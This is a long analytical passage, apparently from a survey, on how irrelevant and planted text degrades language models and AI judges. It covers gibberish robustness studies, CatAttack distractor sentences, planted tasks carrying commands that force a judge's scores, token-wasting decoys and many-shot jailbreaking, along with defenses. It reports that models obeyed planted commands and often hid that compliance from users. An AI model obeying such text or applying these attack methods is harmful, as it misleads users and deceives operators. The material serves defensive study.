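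Citing helped least where it might have been expected to help most. On all three sets with retrieved documents, the small DeepSeek model did slightly worse with the extra reward than with the reward for correct answers alone. On one of them, Musique, it scored 30.3 against 34.3, and both are far below its original clean score of 60.0. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained about two points on each of the three sets from the extra reward. (The biggest gain reported for the third model, Qwen3-4B, from 35.7 to 55.5 with random documents, appears to be a slip. The eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of about 44.7.)

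Training on examples can reduce the effect of irrelevant text under other conditions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model without chat training, found that scores on factual questions fell by 30 to 40% when the questions came with documents that did not contain the answer. After training on questions and answers with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

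An average can also hide damage. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words such as "grfogdm" before questions from four public tests. They used eight models, most with reasoning switched off and the rest at their lowest reasoning setting. Each model answered each question 20 times without the gibberish and 20 times with it, spread over ten different gibberish strings.

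For each question, the change is the share of correct answers with the gibberish minus the share without it. The study summarizes these changes in two ways:

- **Instability** is the average size of the change, ignoring whether it is a gain or a loss. For N questions with changes Δ₁ to Δₙ, it is (|Δ₁| + … + |Δₙ|) / N.
- **Worst-tail degradation** is the average loss among the 10% of questions that lose the most.

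Suppose a test has ten questions:

| Question | Correct without gibberish | Correct with gibberish | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | −50 |
| 2 | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| 3 | 20% | 60% | +40 |
| 4 | 50% | 80% | +30 |
| 5 to 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Average accuracy is 83% in both conditions, so the model looks unaffected. Its instability is (50 + 20 + 40 + 30) / 10 = 14 points. The worst tenth of the test is question 1, so worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

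Chance alone would produce some change, because a model sampled 20 times and then 20 times again will rarely get the same score both times. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect from the answers without gibberish and subtracted it. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the correction cut worst-tail degradation from 20.6 points to 10.0. The table shows corrected figures for MMLU-Pro and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

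| Model and test | Accuracy without gibberish | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, MMLU-Pro | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-5.5, GPQA | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| gpt-5.4, GPQA | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

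Mistral-Large-3 lost only three or four points on average, but on the worst tenth of the questions it lost about half of its attempts. Gibberish raised the GPQA accuracy of one model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, by 8.5 points.

When gpt-5.4 did worse on MMLU-Pro, the new mistakes were mostly calculation errors. One question asks for 22 / 2 + 9. Without gibberish, the model first wrote 19, then worked through the sum and changed its answer to 20. With gibberish, it also started with 19, but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. A model that gives its answer before doing the arithmetic may be unusually easy to disrupt.

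### Whether an attacker could aim the effect

To benefit from this, Halvorsen would have to know which questions gibberish shifts in its favor. Testing gibberish on another company's model would not help, because the effects on individual questions don't carry over between models. Across pairs of models, the correlation between the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions averaged 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.02. The tenth of questions worst affected in each model overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. Noise cannot explain the lack of correlation, because a true correlation of 0.30 would still have been measured as at least 0.22.

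Gibberish can affect even two versions of one model differently. In a separate test on MMLU, the changes it caused in Gemma before and after chat training had a correlation of 0.01, so an update to the assistant could make what an attacker had learned useless. The effect also depends on the amount of gibberish. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens and by 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08, so a page that Halvorsen had tested alone might have a different effect among nineteen other documents.

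Someone who can query the deployed assistant itself has better prospects. In gpt-5.4, the questions that gibberish affected were partly the same ones that random web pages or unrelated questions affected, with an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. The model's uncertainty about a question also weakly predicted how much its accuracy would change, but not in which direction. The study averaged over ten strings, so it does not show how much one carefully selected string could change a single answer.

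The effect of on-topic text is much more predictable in direction. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. The passages, with a median length of 37 words, lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points. Every model did worse except Claude Sonnet 4, which barely changed, and the largest drop was 27.3 points. An attacker could therefore expect such a passage to lower a model's accuracy without first testing it on that model.

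A buyer reading the assistant's explanation would also get little warning that the answer was wrong. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning in 84.6% of responses with the passage and 85.9% without it. But the problems are available only on request, so outsiders can't easily check that every passage is irrelevant. This matters because the audit of GSM-NoOp found that many of its supposedly irrelevant clauses were relevant.

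Some weaknesses seem to carry over between models. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) examined whether models that solve a competition mathematics problem still solve it after a rewrite that leaves the answer unchanged. When two of its four open models had a label for the same problem, the labels agreed in all 20 pairs. That is a small sample, and rewriting a problem is different from putting text beside it. Halvorsen can't reword the buyer's question. Still, the result suggests that a question whose solution is fragile for one model may be fragile for many, even if gibberish disturbs different questions.

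### The effect of length alone

Gibberish hardly changed the average accuracy of current models, which seems to conflict with reports that longer input alone is harmful. The best-known of these is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. In its main test, a model had to find one sentence in a long text, such as the one giving the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and fell faster when the question and the sentence shared fewer words.

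Chroma then added sentences that nearly matched, such as advice from a college professor. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the text got longer. All 18 models did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were in random order than when they formed a coherent essay. The study did not test any explanation for this result.

A more realistic test used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The models did consistently better with about 300 tokens of relevant excerpts than with the full history of about 113,000 tokens. The full history also contains misleading passages and leaves the model to find the relevant ones, so the gap does not measure the effect of length alone. In the sentence-finding test, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often said that they could not find the answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident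 wrong one. For the purchasing assistant, a refusal would be a loss of availability, and a confident wrong answer would be a loss of integrity. Chroma has an interest in concluding that shorter contexts are better because it sells retrieval software, but it published the code for its tests.

Du and colleagues tried harder to isolate the effect of length. Besides masking tokens, they filled the gap between a problem and its question with blank space. With 30,000 blank tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48 points lower at adding up three numbers from a list. When they moved the problem next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral-7B up to 17. The models could still retrieve the problem. With essays as filler, Llama could recite 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems word for word, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

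Larger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task, 1 point on MMLU and 7 points on GSM8K, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The figures for Claude are hard to use because two different tasks have identical rows. Its MMLU score also drops to 14.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing, which points to a problem with the answer format. Length alone seriously harmed small models from 2023 and 2024 and usually lowered the scores of larger ones by a few points. That fits the near-zero averages in the gibberish experiment.

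As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant text and then solve the problem from the copy in a new, short context. With about 26,000 tokens of essays added to the prompt, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about a set of documents. The method depends on the model copying the right passage, and it might also copy a planted page that looks relevant.

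### Irrelevant rules in logic problems

Some models can ignore a lot of text when it is clearly separate from the problem. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (November 2026), Islam, Ameen and Hamid gave 16 open models a chain of four if-then rules and asked whether the conclusion followed. They mixed in up to 128 irrelevant rules about other made-up names. Nine models never fell below 95% accuracy. The weakest, deepseek-r1:14b, fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules.

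These scores probably overstate the models' resistance. The correct answer to every problem was "True", so a model that habitually answered "True" would get full marks. Some results suggest such a habit. When Islam and colleagues added a rule that contradicted the chain, the correct answer became "Indeterminate", but the seven models without reasoning training scored almost zero, usually because they answered "True". That part of the test was harsh, because the prompt had not told them to use "Indeterminate" for contradictions. Each score is also based on only 20 problems.

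The irrelevant rules shared no names with the chain, which made them easy to ignore. A small test by Ghaffari and colleagues shows how much such overlap matters. Their model had to find a numeric code among up to 100 other sentences. Codes with a different label, such as "backup code", did not lower its accuracy. Sentences identical to the right one except for the number brought its accuracy close to zero, although these are contradictions more than distractions.

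### Why more reasoning helps in some tests and hurts in others

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and this made them steadier in the gibberish experiment. Even the low reasoning setting sharply reduced gpt-5.4's instability and worst-tail degradation. Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. Going from medium to high effort brought no further reduction for gpt-5.4 or gpt-5.5. At high effort, gpt-5.4 made almost no calculation errors and mostly erred by solving the wrong problem or applying the wrong rule.

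*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found the opposite with distractors that resemble part of the problem. One simple question mentions a cat and a dog, then adds a probability that they have certain weights. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, while OpenAI's o3 was steadier.

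The content of the distractor explains much of this difference. A model can't use gibberish in its reasoning, so the extra steps mostly catch mistakes. But it can put an irrelevant probability straight into a calculation, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do this. In NoisyBench, models wrote more and were right less often as the distractor became more similar to the question. Making the distractor longer did not have this effect. With gibberish, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b at high effort wrote about 20% less reasoning than without it.

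Long reasoning may also be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell with length when it chose how long to reason, but did not change significantly when the researchers controlled the length. Its long chains were therefore probably a symptom. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both conditions, so the additional reasoning itself seems to have made that model less accurate.

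Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, added irrelevant objects to images and found that the models' accuracy fell while their reasoning stayed about the same length. Irrelevant sentences in the question lengthened the reasoning, as they do in models that only read text. With the added objects, accuracy depended more on how much of the reasoning was about the distractor than on its length.

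Training a model to reason can also make it more vulnerable to irrelevant details. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant details to 506 charts, diagrams and photographs. They compared six reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and all six reasoning models lost more accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points, its reasoning version lost 4.0, and GPT-5 lost 3.6.

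Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure the loss in accuracy. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because models with and without it lost a similar number of percentage points. The last column of the table gives the same losses as a share of the answers that were correct without the passage.

| Models | Correct without passage | Correct with passage | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
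|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 that reason by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| 16 that can reason but do not by default | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| 5 with no reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

By this measure, the models that reason by default lost about half as much as those that cannot reason. This may be only because they are newer and better models, since Akimitsu compared different models and did not switch reasoning on and off in the same one. Accuracy with the distractor present may be the most useful figure for someone relying on the purchasing assistant, and the reasoning models were well ahead on it.

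The newest models in these experiments include gpt-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7 Max, and there do not seem to be published results for later models. Random text probably has little effect on the most capable of those later models, since gpt-5.5 was already the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning, and Qwen3.7 Max was both the most accurate on the economics problems and among the least affected. But better scores on ordinary tests do not guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues compared open models before and after chat training and found that both MMLU accuracy and instability had risen. In Gemma-4-12B, worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 points to 40.7.

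## Experiments with text planted to mislead a solver or a judge

Random text changes individual answers in ways that an outsider can hardly predict, so someone who wants a model to fail has to search for text that works. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) automated this search in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. They wanted sentences that would cause mistakes on any mathematics problem, so that an attacker could reuse them without knowing the question. The sentences found by their method, CatAttack, include one about cats sleeping for most of their lives.

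### A search on a cheaper model

Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query thousands of times, so Rajeev and colleagues searched for misleading text using DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024. They then tested only the successful text on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released a month later. They took 2,000 problems from several public collections and dropped the 382 that V3 got wrong. For each of the other 1,618, GPT-4o added words before or after the problem, V3 answered, and a third model compared the answer with the correct one. If V3 was still right, GPT-4o looked at the failed attempt and wrote another, up to twenty times.

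V3 eventually gave a wrong answer on 574 problems, or 35%. Part of this may be chance. With twenty attempts per problem, a model that made a mistake on 2% of attempts, regardless of the added words, would get 33% of problems wrong at least once. R1 then got 114 of the 574 altered problems wrong, a transfer rate of 20%.

The researchers checked R1's failures by hand. Only 60% of the problems kept their original meaning after GPT-4o altered them, and on about 80% of those, R1's answer differed from the researchers' own solution. If both shares apply to all 114 apparent failures, about 55 are real, or 3.4% of the problems attacked.

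Rajeev and colleagues looked through the real failures and picked three sentences they could attach to any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the fact about cats, and a question about whether the answer might be around 175.

Of the planted texts, only the cat fact is irrelevant to nearly every problem. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers the $25,000 in ten months. Her monthly revenue is $4,000, but with the savings advice added, V3 answered $4,625, which would be correct if Kim saved a fifth of her profit and used the rest to recover the cost. The question about 175 is a hint at a wrong answer. On a triangle problem whose answer is 61, R1 normally wrote about 2,300 tokens. With the hint it wrote 16,400, found no solution that fit, and settled on 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it.

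### What the 300% figure measures

The paper's abstract reports an increase of more than 300% in the likelihood of a wrong answer. This figure is based on another 225 problems from nine sources. R1 got 4.5% of them wrong with the added sentences and 1.5% wrong without them, or about ten problems compared with three or four. The error rate therefore tripled, which is an increase of 200%, but The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* repeated the 300% figure in a heading above the two rates.

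The model also had more chances to fail with the sentences than without them. The 4.5% is the share of problems on which at least one of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, while the 1.5% appears to be the error rate of a single unaltered run, averaged over ten runs. If errors were independent, three unaltered runs would include at least one error on 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4% of problems.

The table shows error rates in percent. For single sentences, the paper gives only multiples of the ordinary error rate (1.7, 1.0 and 2.0 for R1). The table converts these multiples to percentages on the assumption that they are in the same order as the paper's list of sentences.

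| Model | Nothing added | Savings advice | Cat fact | Suggested number | Any of the three | Three unaltered runs, errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

The last two columns are almost equal, so repeated tries could account for the whole combined result. They probably account for only part of it, because several runs often fail on the same hard problems. The paper does not define the baseline precisely. If the baseline counted a problem as failed after any error in ten runs, the bias would go the other way.

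Comparing one sentence with none avoids this difficulty. The suggested number doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice raised it by 70% and the cat fact had no effect. The abstract's claim that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer matches neither model's results. Even the doubling of R1's error rate amounts to only three or four extra failures among 225 problems.

### The later version and related tests

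Rajeev and colleagues presented a larger version at the COLM 2025 conference. According to *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, a summary by Weights & Biases, which makes tools for AI developers, this version used 1,000 GSM8K problems and more models, some of which became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly. The larger sample makes the effect more credible, but the figure is again relative, and a rise from 0.5% to 4% would also be a 700% increase. Their code, published as Collinear AI's *CatAttack*, runs each sentence six times by default. The "attack success rate" it reports is the multiple by which errors increase, so it can't be compared with the share of attempts that succeed.

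The later version also reports tests of two defenses. Telling models to ignore unrelated statements reduced the errors without eliminating them, and training on examples helped some models but failed against sentences not in the training data.

No one seems to have independently replicated CatAttack. In the most similar tests, the damage depends on how well the added text fits the problem. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to mathematics problems in Bangla, and reasoning models lost between 14.2 and 19.9 points. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the one in the question, much like the neighbor's shampoo in GSM-IC. These losses are larger than any single CatAttack sentence caused, though the models and the language differ.

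*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* analyzes which changes to olympiad problems cause models to fail. Surface changes, which seem to include added distractors, were decisive in at most 10% of cases, while an added premise that contradicts the problem was decisive in 43%. These shares come from only seven problems. The contradictions also differ from distractors because the right response to them is to report that no solution exists. In a separate test with 164 contradictory problems, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small model from 2025, did not notice the contradiction in any of 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them. The model overlooked the added text, so training a model to disregard whatever looks out of place could make this failure more common.

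These results suggest that a sentence about cats on Halvorsen's page would have very little effect on the purchasing assistant. A plausible false hint, or figures that seem to belong in the comparison, would be more dangerous.

### Planted puzzles with commands attached

Halvorsen could also plant a second task for the model to do. In *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested planted tasks on six reasoning models. They assumed that the attacker can insert text into the user's part of the prompt but cannot see the operator's instructions, the model's weights or its training data. An attack succeeds if the model completes its real task without the planted text but fails with it.

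Each planted text combined a task with a command telling the model what to output, such as a higher score for one of two answers. The tasks were competition mathematics, programming problems, logic puzzles, bracket matching and simple arithmetic. For comparison, the researchers also planted commands without a task, in four common styles, and averaged the results.

The researchers measured accuracy with and without the planted text. An AI judge also computed a distraction rate, separately for the reasoning and the final answer. This rate is the share of responses that followed the planted command or used any tokens on the planted task.

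In JudgeLM, one of their five test sets, the model acts as an AI judge and scores two answers to the same prompt. The researchers check whether its preference matches a reference verdict of first, second or tie, and the table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched.

| Model and release date | No planted text | Planted task with command | Plain command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 85.0 | 79.9 to 83.4 | 84.5 |
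| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 70.5 | below 1 to 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, April 2025 | 71.2 | below 1 to 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, April 2025 | 68.9 | below 1 to 2.5 | below 1 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning, April 2025 | 60.8 | below 1 to 4.3 | below 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, January 2025 | 54.0 | 1.9 to 20.9 | 11.9 |

### Distraction and obedience

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to distracted reasoning, but the judges mostly seem to have obeyed the planted text. Plain commands did almost as much damage as the puzzles in every model that collapsed. A judge that had only lost track of its task would still be right some of the time, since there are only three possible verdicts. Agreement near zero means the judge either favored the wrong answer almost every time or stopped giving usable scores. R1 more likely obeyed the planted text, because 93% to 100% of its final answers counted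 as distracted.

The results on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of the MMLU exam, support the same conclusion. The planted command was to choose option E, but MMLU questions only have options A to D. A model that followed the command would therefore score zero, while one that was confused and guessing would score about 25%. R1's score fell from 89.2% to below 1% with every kind of planted text, including plain commands.

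Planted text can distract a judge model without making it much less accurate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet acted as a judge and the planted text was a programming task, 79.4% of its final answers counted as distracted, but its accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 81.7%. It apparently often worked on the planted task and then judged the two answers on their merits.

The two effects also differ in response length. R1 normally used 933 tokens to judge a pair of answers. Plain commands reduced this to 519, as one would expect if the model simply gave the verdict it was told to give. Programming tasks increased it to 5,793.

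On other kinds of work, the puzzles lowered scores much more than plain commands did. R1's score on a test of tool use fell from 49.8% to 46.2% with plain commands and to 9.2% with programming tasks. The distilled Llama model's score on a test of following instructions about format and length fell from 56.4% to 53.3% with plain commands and to 10.2% with programming tasks. Its responses with programming tasks averaged 28,718 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so it probably ran out of space before answering many of the questions.

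The study reports no condition with the puzzle but without a command about the output, so it does not measure distraction directly. The safest reading is that these models, apart from Claude, followed nearly any command about a verdict, and that puzzles were an additional problem in longer tasks. A filter for commands would therefore address most of the judging failures, while removing difficult puzzles would not.

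The position of the planted text also mattered. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy fell by 60.4% when the text was at the end of the prompt, 52.5% when it was in the middle and 48.7% when it was at the start. The "up to 60%" in the paper's abstract corresponds to the average for the end position, and some individual losses were larger. Halvorsen normally can't decide where its page will appear among twenty documents, but if the assistant always put the supplier's "company description" last, Halvorsen would get the most effective position without any effort.

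### Compliance that the final answer does not reveal

Many chatbots and other applications show users only the final answer, or a summary of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined whether someone reading only the final answer could tell that a model had followed a planted instruction. They had Claude Sonnet 4 sort the distracted responses into three groups. The figures are percentages of each model's distracted responses.

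| Model | Worked on the planted task without remarking on it | Openly mentioned the planted instruction | Followed it in the reasoning and hid it in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46 | 24 | 30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19 | 6 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19 | 39 | 42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 56 | 36 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 44 | 2 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57 | 13 | 30 |

The researchers call the last pattern covert compliance, which suggests a wish to deceive, but a model that didn't mention the instruction may simply have been following it. The only plain command printed in full in the paper's appendix includes both fixed scores for the judge to give and a direction not to mention the instruction. The required output was also just a pair of scores, which left little room to disclose it.

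Under either explanation, a buyer who saw only "Halvorsen 9, Northgate 3" would have no sign that anything was wrong. The reasoning would often contain one, so an operator who can read it has a better chance of catching this kind of attack than the buyer.

### Training a model to ignore planted tasks

Zhang and colleagues also trained four of the open models to resist planted tasks. They planted tasks in ordinary prompts, collected responses from three other models, and kept about 5,100 that completed the real task and ignored the planted one. They first trained the four models to imitate these responses. They then used 1,500 pairs, each with a good response and a distracted one, to train the models to prefer the good one.

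The table shows the results for judging, averaged over planted mathematics, programming and logic tasks in the middle of the prompt.

| Model | With planted tasks, before training | With planted tasks, after training | No planted text, before | No planted text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 57.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.1 | 32.0 | 68.9 | 71.5 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 2.4 | 15.2 | 60.8 | 61.0 |
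| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2 | 3.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |

Qwen3-8B recovered most of what it had lost but scored two points lower on clean prompts. The distilled Llama model got slightly worse as a judge. Nearly all the improvement came from imitating good responses, and training on the preference pairs alone had almost no effect.

The largest gain reported for the Llama model seems to be a mistake. The paper's summary table lists the model's accuracy at following instructions under attack as 56.6%, a rise of 39.9 points. The detailed results for the three kinds of task are 16.5%, 18.1% and 22.0%, which add up to 56.6% but average 18.9%, so the real gain is about two points.

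The training data also contained the same kinds of planted task as the tests, so Qwen3-8B's recovery shows only that training can teach a model to resist a familiar attack. An attacker would try an unfamiliar one, and training may protect less against it, since a similar remedy failed against new CatAttack sentences.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, a standard way to train reasoning models, makes a model easier to distract. They compared OLMo-2-7B before and after such training, but their published numbers show the opposite. With planted arithmetic, for example, the model scored 0.7% on MMLU-Redux before the training and 9.7% after it. Swapping the column headings would make the numbers match the text, so this may be a labeling error, and the comparison as published supports neither conclusion.

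### Other attacks on AI judges

The most extensive comparison of attacks on AI judges is RobustJudge, from the 2025 paper *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. According to the 2026 survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, RobustJudge covers 15 attacks, 7 defenses and 12 models, and simple handwritten attacks did surprisingly well. The choice of prompt template, the judge's fixed scoring instructions, changed robustness by up to 40 percentage points. This may be the most useful finding for anyone who runs a judge, because a template is far easier to change than a model.

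RobustJudge also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba, and ordinary attacks on it failed. The researchers then had a model rewrite the answer repeatedly to earn a higher score, the same kind of search as in CatAttack, and added a long irrelevant ending. Together, these methods raised the average of the partial scores from about 1.5 to over 6.0.

The long ending worked with text that the search had already optimized, so the result does not show that a long irrelevant ending alone raises a score. The survey attributes the effect to the judge's limited attention, which would fit the softmax account. But the ending might also have helped the rest of the text get past the service's defenses.

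Completely irrelevant text can sometimes win comparisons scored by an AI judge. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes an experiment in which "null models", programs that return the same output for every question, won surprisingly many comparisons on some benchmarks with AI judges. Because that output contains no answer, it can win only through its effect on the judge.

In tests from 2026, judges were still vulnerable, although the models were often old. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) measured attack success rates over four tasks, with 200 trials per model. GPT-4, from 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, were among the more resistant, with rates between 25.3% and 45.7%. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from 2025, was the most vulnerable under three of the four attacks. Attacks that changed the operator's instructions worked considerably better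 than attacks through the text being judged. A supplier or a job applicant could normally change only the judged text, so a figure that combines both kinds of attack would overstate how often they could succeed.

The same work separates attacks that give the judge a command from attacks that influence it through content. A filter can often recognize commands by their wording, including those to AI reviewers that some authors have hidden in submitted papers, but content attacks contain no such wording. The proposed defense is to compare the verdicts of several models, on the assumption that text tuned to one of them will not affect the others in the same way. This assumption is reasonable for gibberish, whose effects hardly carry over between models, but weaker for text found by a search, since a fifth of the problems that fooled DeepSeek V3 also led R1 to a wrong answer.

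*Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that wrappers that change a text's presentation but not its content can reverse the verdicts of judges that decide whether a response is safe.

Judges that also process images have a similar weakness. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found several of them highly vulnerable to attacks that raise scores. Their own attack raises the score indirectly, by altering the item so that the judge becomes more likely to answer "yes" to simple questions about it and represents it internally more like a high-scoring item. An attacker can prepare this without knowing exactly how the score will be requested. The resulting bias toward approval resembles the preference for "Yes" or "No" that Sainath measured in small text models.

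Figures of this kind do not seem to have been published for the leading models of late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already hard to manipulate with explicit planted instructions in early 2025, and its successors probably resist them at least as well. That resistance may not extend to attacks through content, which contain no command for a model to refuse.

### Decoys that only waste computation

An attacker may also make a model use more tokens without changing its answer. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted harmless puzzles in the documents that a reasoning model retrieves. The model works on the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then gives the user the normal answer. Rajeev and colleagues cite an increase to as many as 46 times the usual number of tokens for models such as DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o1.

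This attack harms the assistant's availability but not its integrity. An accuracy test would not detect it, and neither would a buyer who checked every recommendation. The signs would be a slower assistant and a larger bill. Halvorsen would gain little from it, but someone who wanted to make the service unusable might gain a lot, because one page can affect every question that retrieves it.

The CatAttack sentences also made responses longer. The table shows how often the response to an altered problem was longer than the response to the original by a given factor.

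| Model and release date | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | 26.4% | 9.9% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini, January 2025 | 16.8% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 28.0% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 2025 | 42.2% | 32.5% | 15.3% |

These figures have no baseline. The length of a model's reasoning varies between runs on the same problem, so some second runs would be 50% longer than the first even without added text. Increases of more than fourfold are harder to explain by chance, but they were rare in every model except the distilled one.

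An operator can limit the damage by capping the number of reasoning tokens. The cap has to be high enough for hard but legitimate questions, and a model that uses all its reasoning tokens on a decoy may return no answer. The operator would then pay less than without a cap, but the attacker would still have made the assistant fail on that question.

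## Experiments with hundreds of planted examples

A planted command or puzzle takes up a few lines. An attacker with much more space can fill the context with worked examples that all contain the same mistake, so that the model makes it too. The attack relies on in-context learning, which is normally useful. For example, a model that reads forty invoices with the right cost code on each can usually code the forty-first correctly.

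### Why examples can outweigh training

One explanation treats the model as if it assigned a probability to each task it might be doing. Training sets the starting probabilities, and every example shifts them toward the task that makes the example most likely. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues turned this idea into a formula in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024).

Suppose that training puts the odds at a million to one against an unwanted pattern, and that each example is twice as likely if the pattern holds as if it doesn't. Each example then doubles the odds that the pattern holds. Twenty examples bring the odds to about even, and thirty bring them to about a thousand to one in favor. If further training raised the starting odds to a trillion to one against, the attacker would need only about twenty more examples to reach the same odds.

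On this account, behavior should switch quite suddenly once the context contains enough examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a similar model to language models' behavior and predicts where the switch occurs. Arora and colleagues do not claim to prove that models work this way. On seven chat-trained models, their formula fitted about as well as three competing formulas, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

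Examples do not always override what a model has already learned. Several researchers have tested this by swapping the labels in the examples, such as by marking favorable reviews as unfavorable, to see whether a model follows them. According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), large models followed swapped labels often enough to score below chance, while GPT-3 models only fell to chance. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), which used sixteen examples, also found larger models easier to sway. But in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), the effect leveled off, and even with as many examples as would fit in the context, models followed swapped labels less accurately than correct ones.

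### From 5 examples to 256

Earlier attacks had used a handful of examples, but *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used hundreds. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model do what its safety training forbids, and the examples showed an assistant doing forbidden things. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, and about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B adopt the unwanted answers.

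The results followed a power law:

expected negative log-probability = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side measures how unlikely the unwanted response is, averaged over requests, and n is the number of examples. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is the lower limit, however many examples are added.

If K is zero, the number of examples needed to reach a given level L is (C/L)^(1/α). With α = 0.5, the number is (C/L)², so training that doubles C only quadruples the number needed. The table uses invented values of C and α to show the typical probability of the unwanted response.

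| C | α | 5 examples | 256 examples | Examples needed for 61% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 2.8% | 61% | 256 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.08% | 37% | 1,024 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.5% | 14% | 65,536 |

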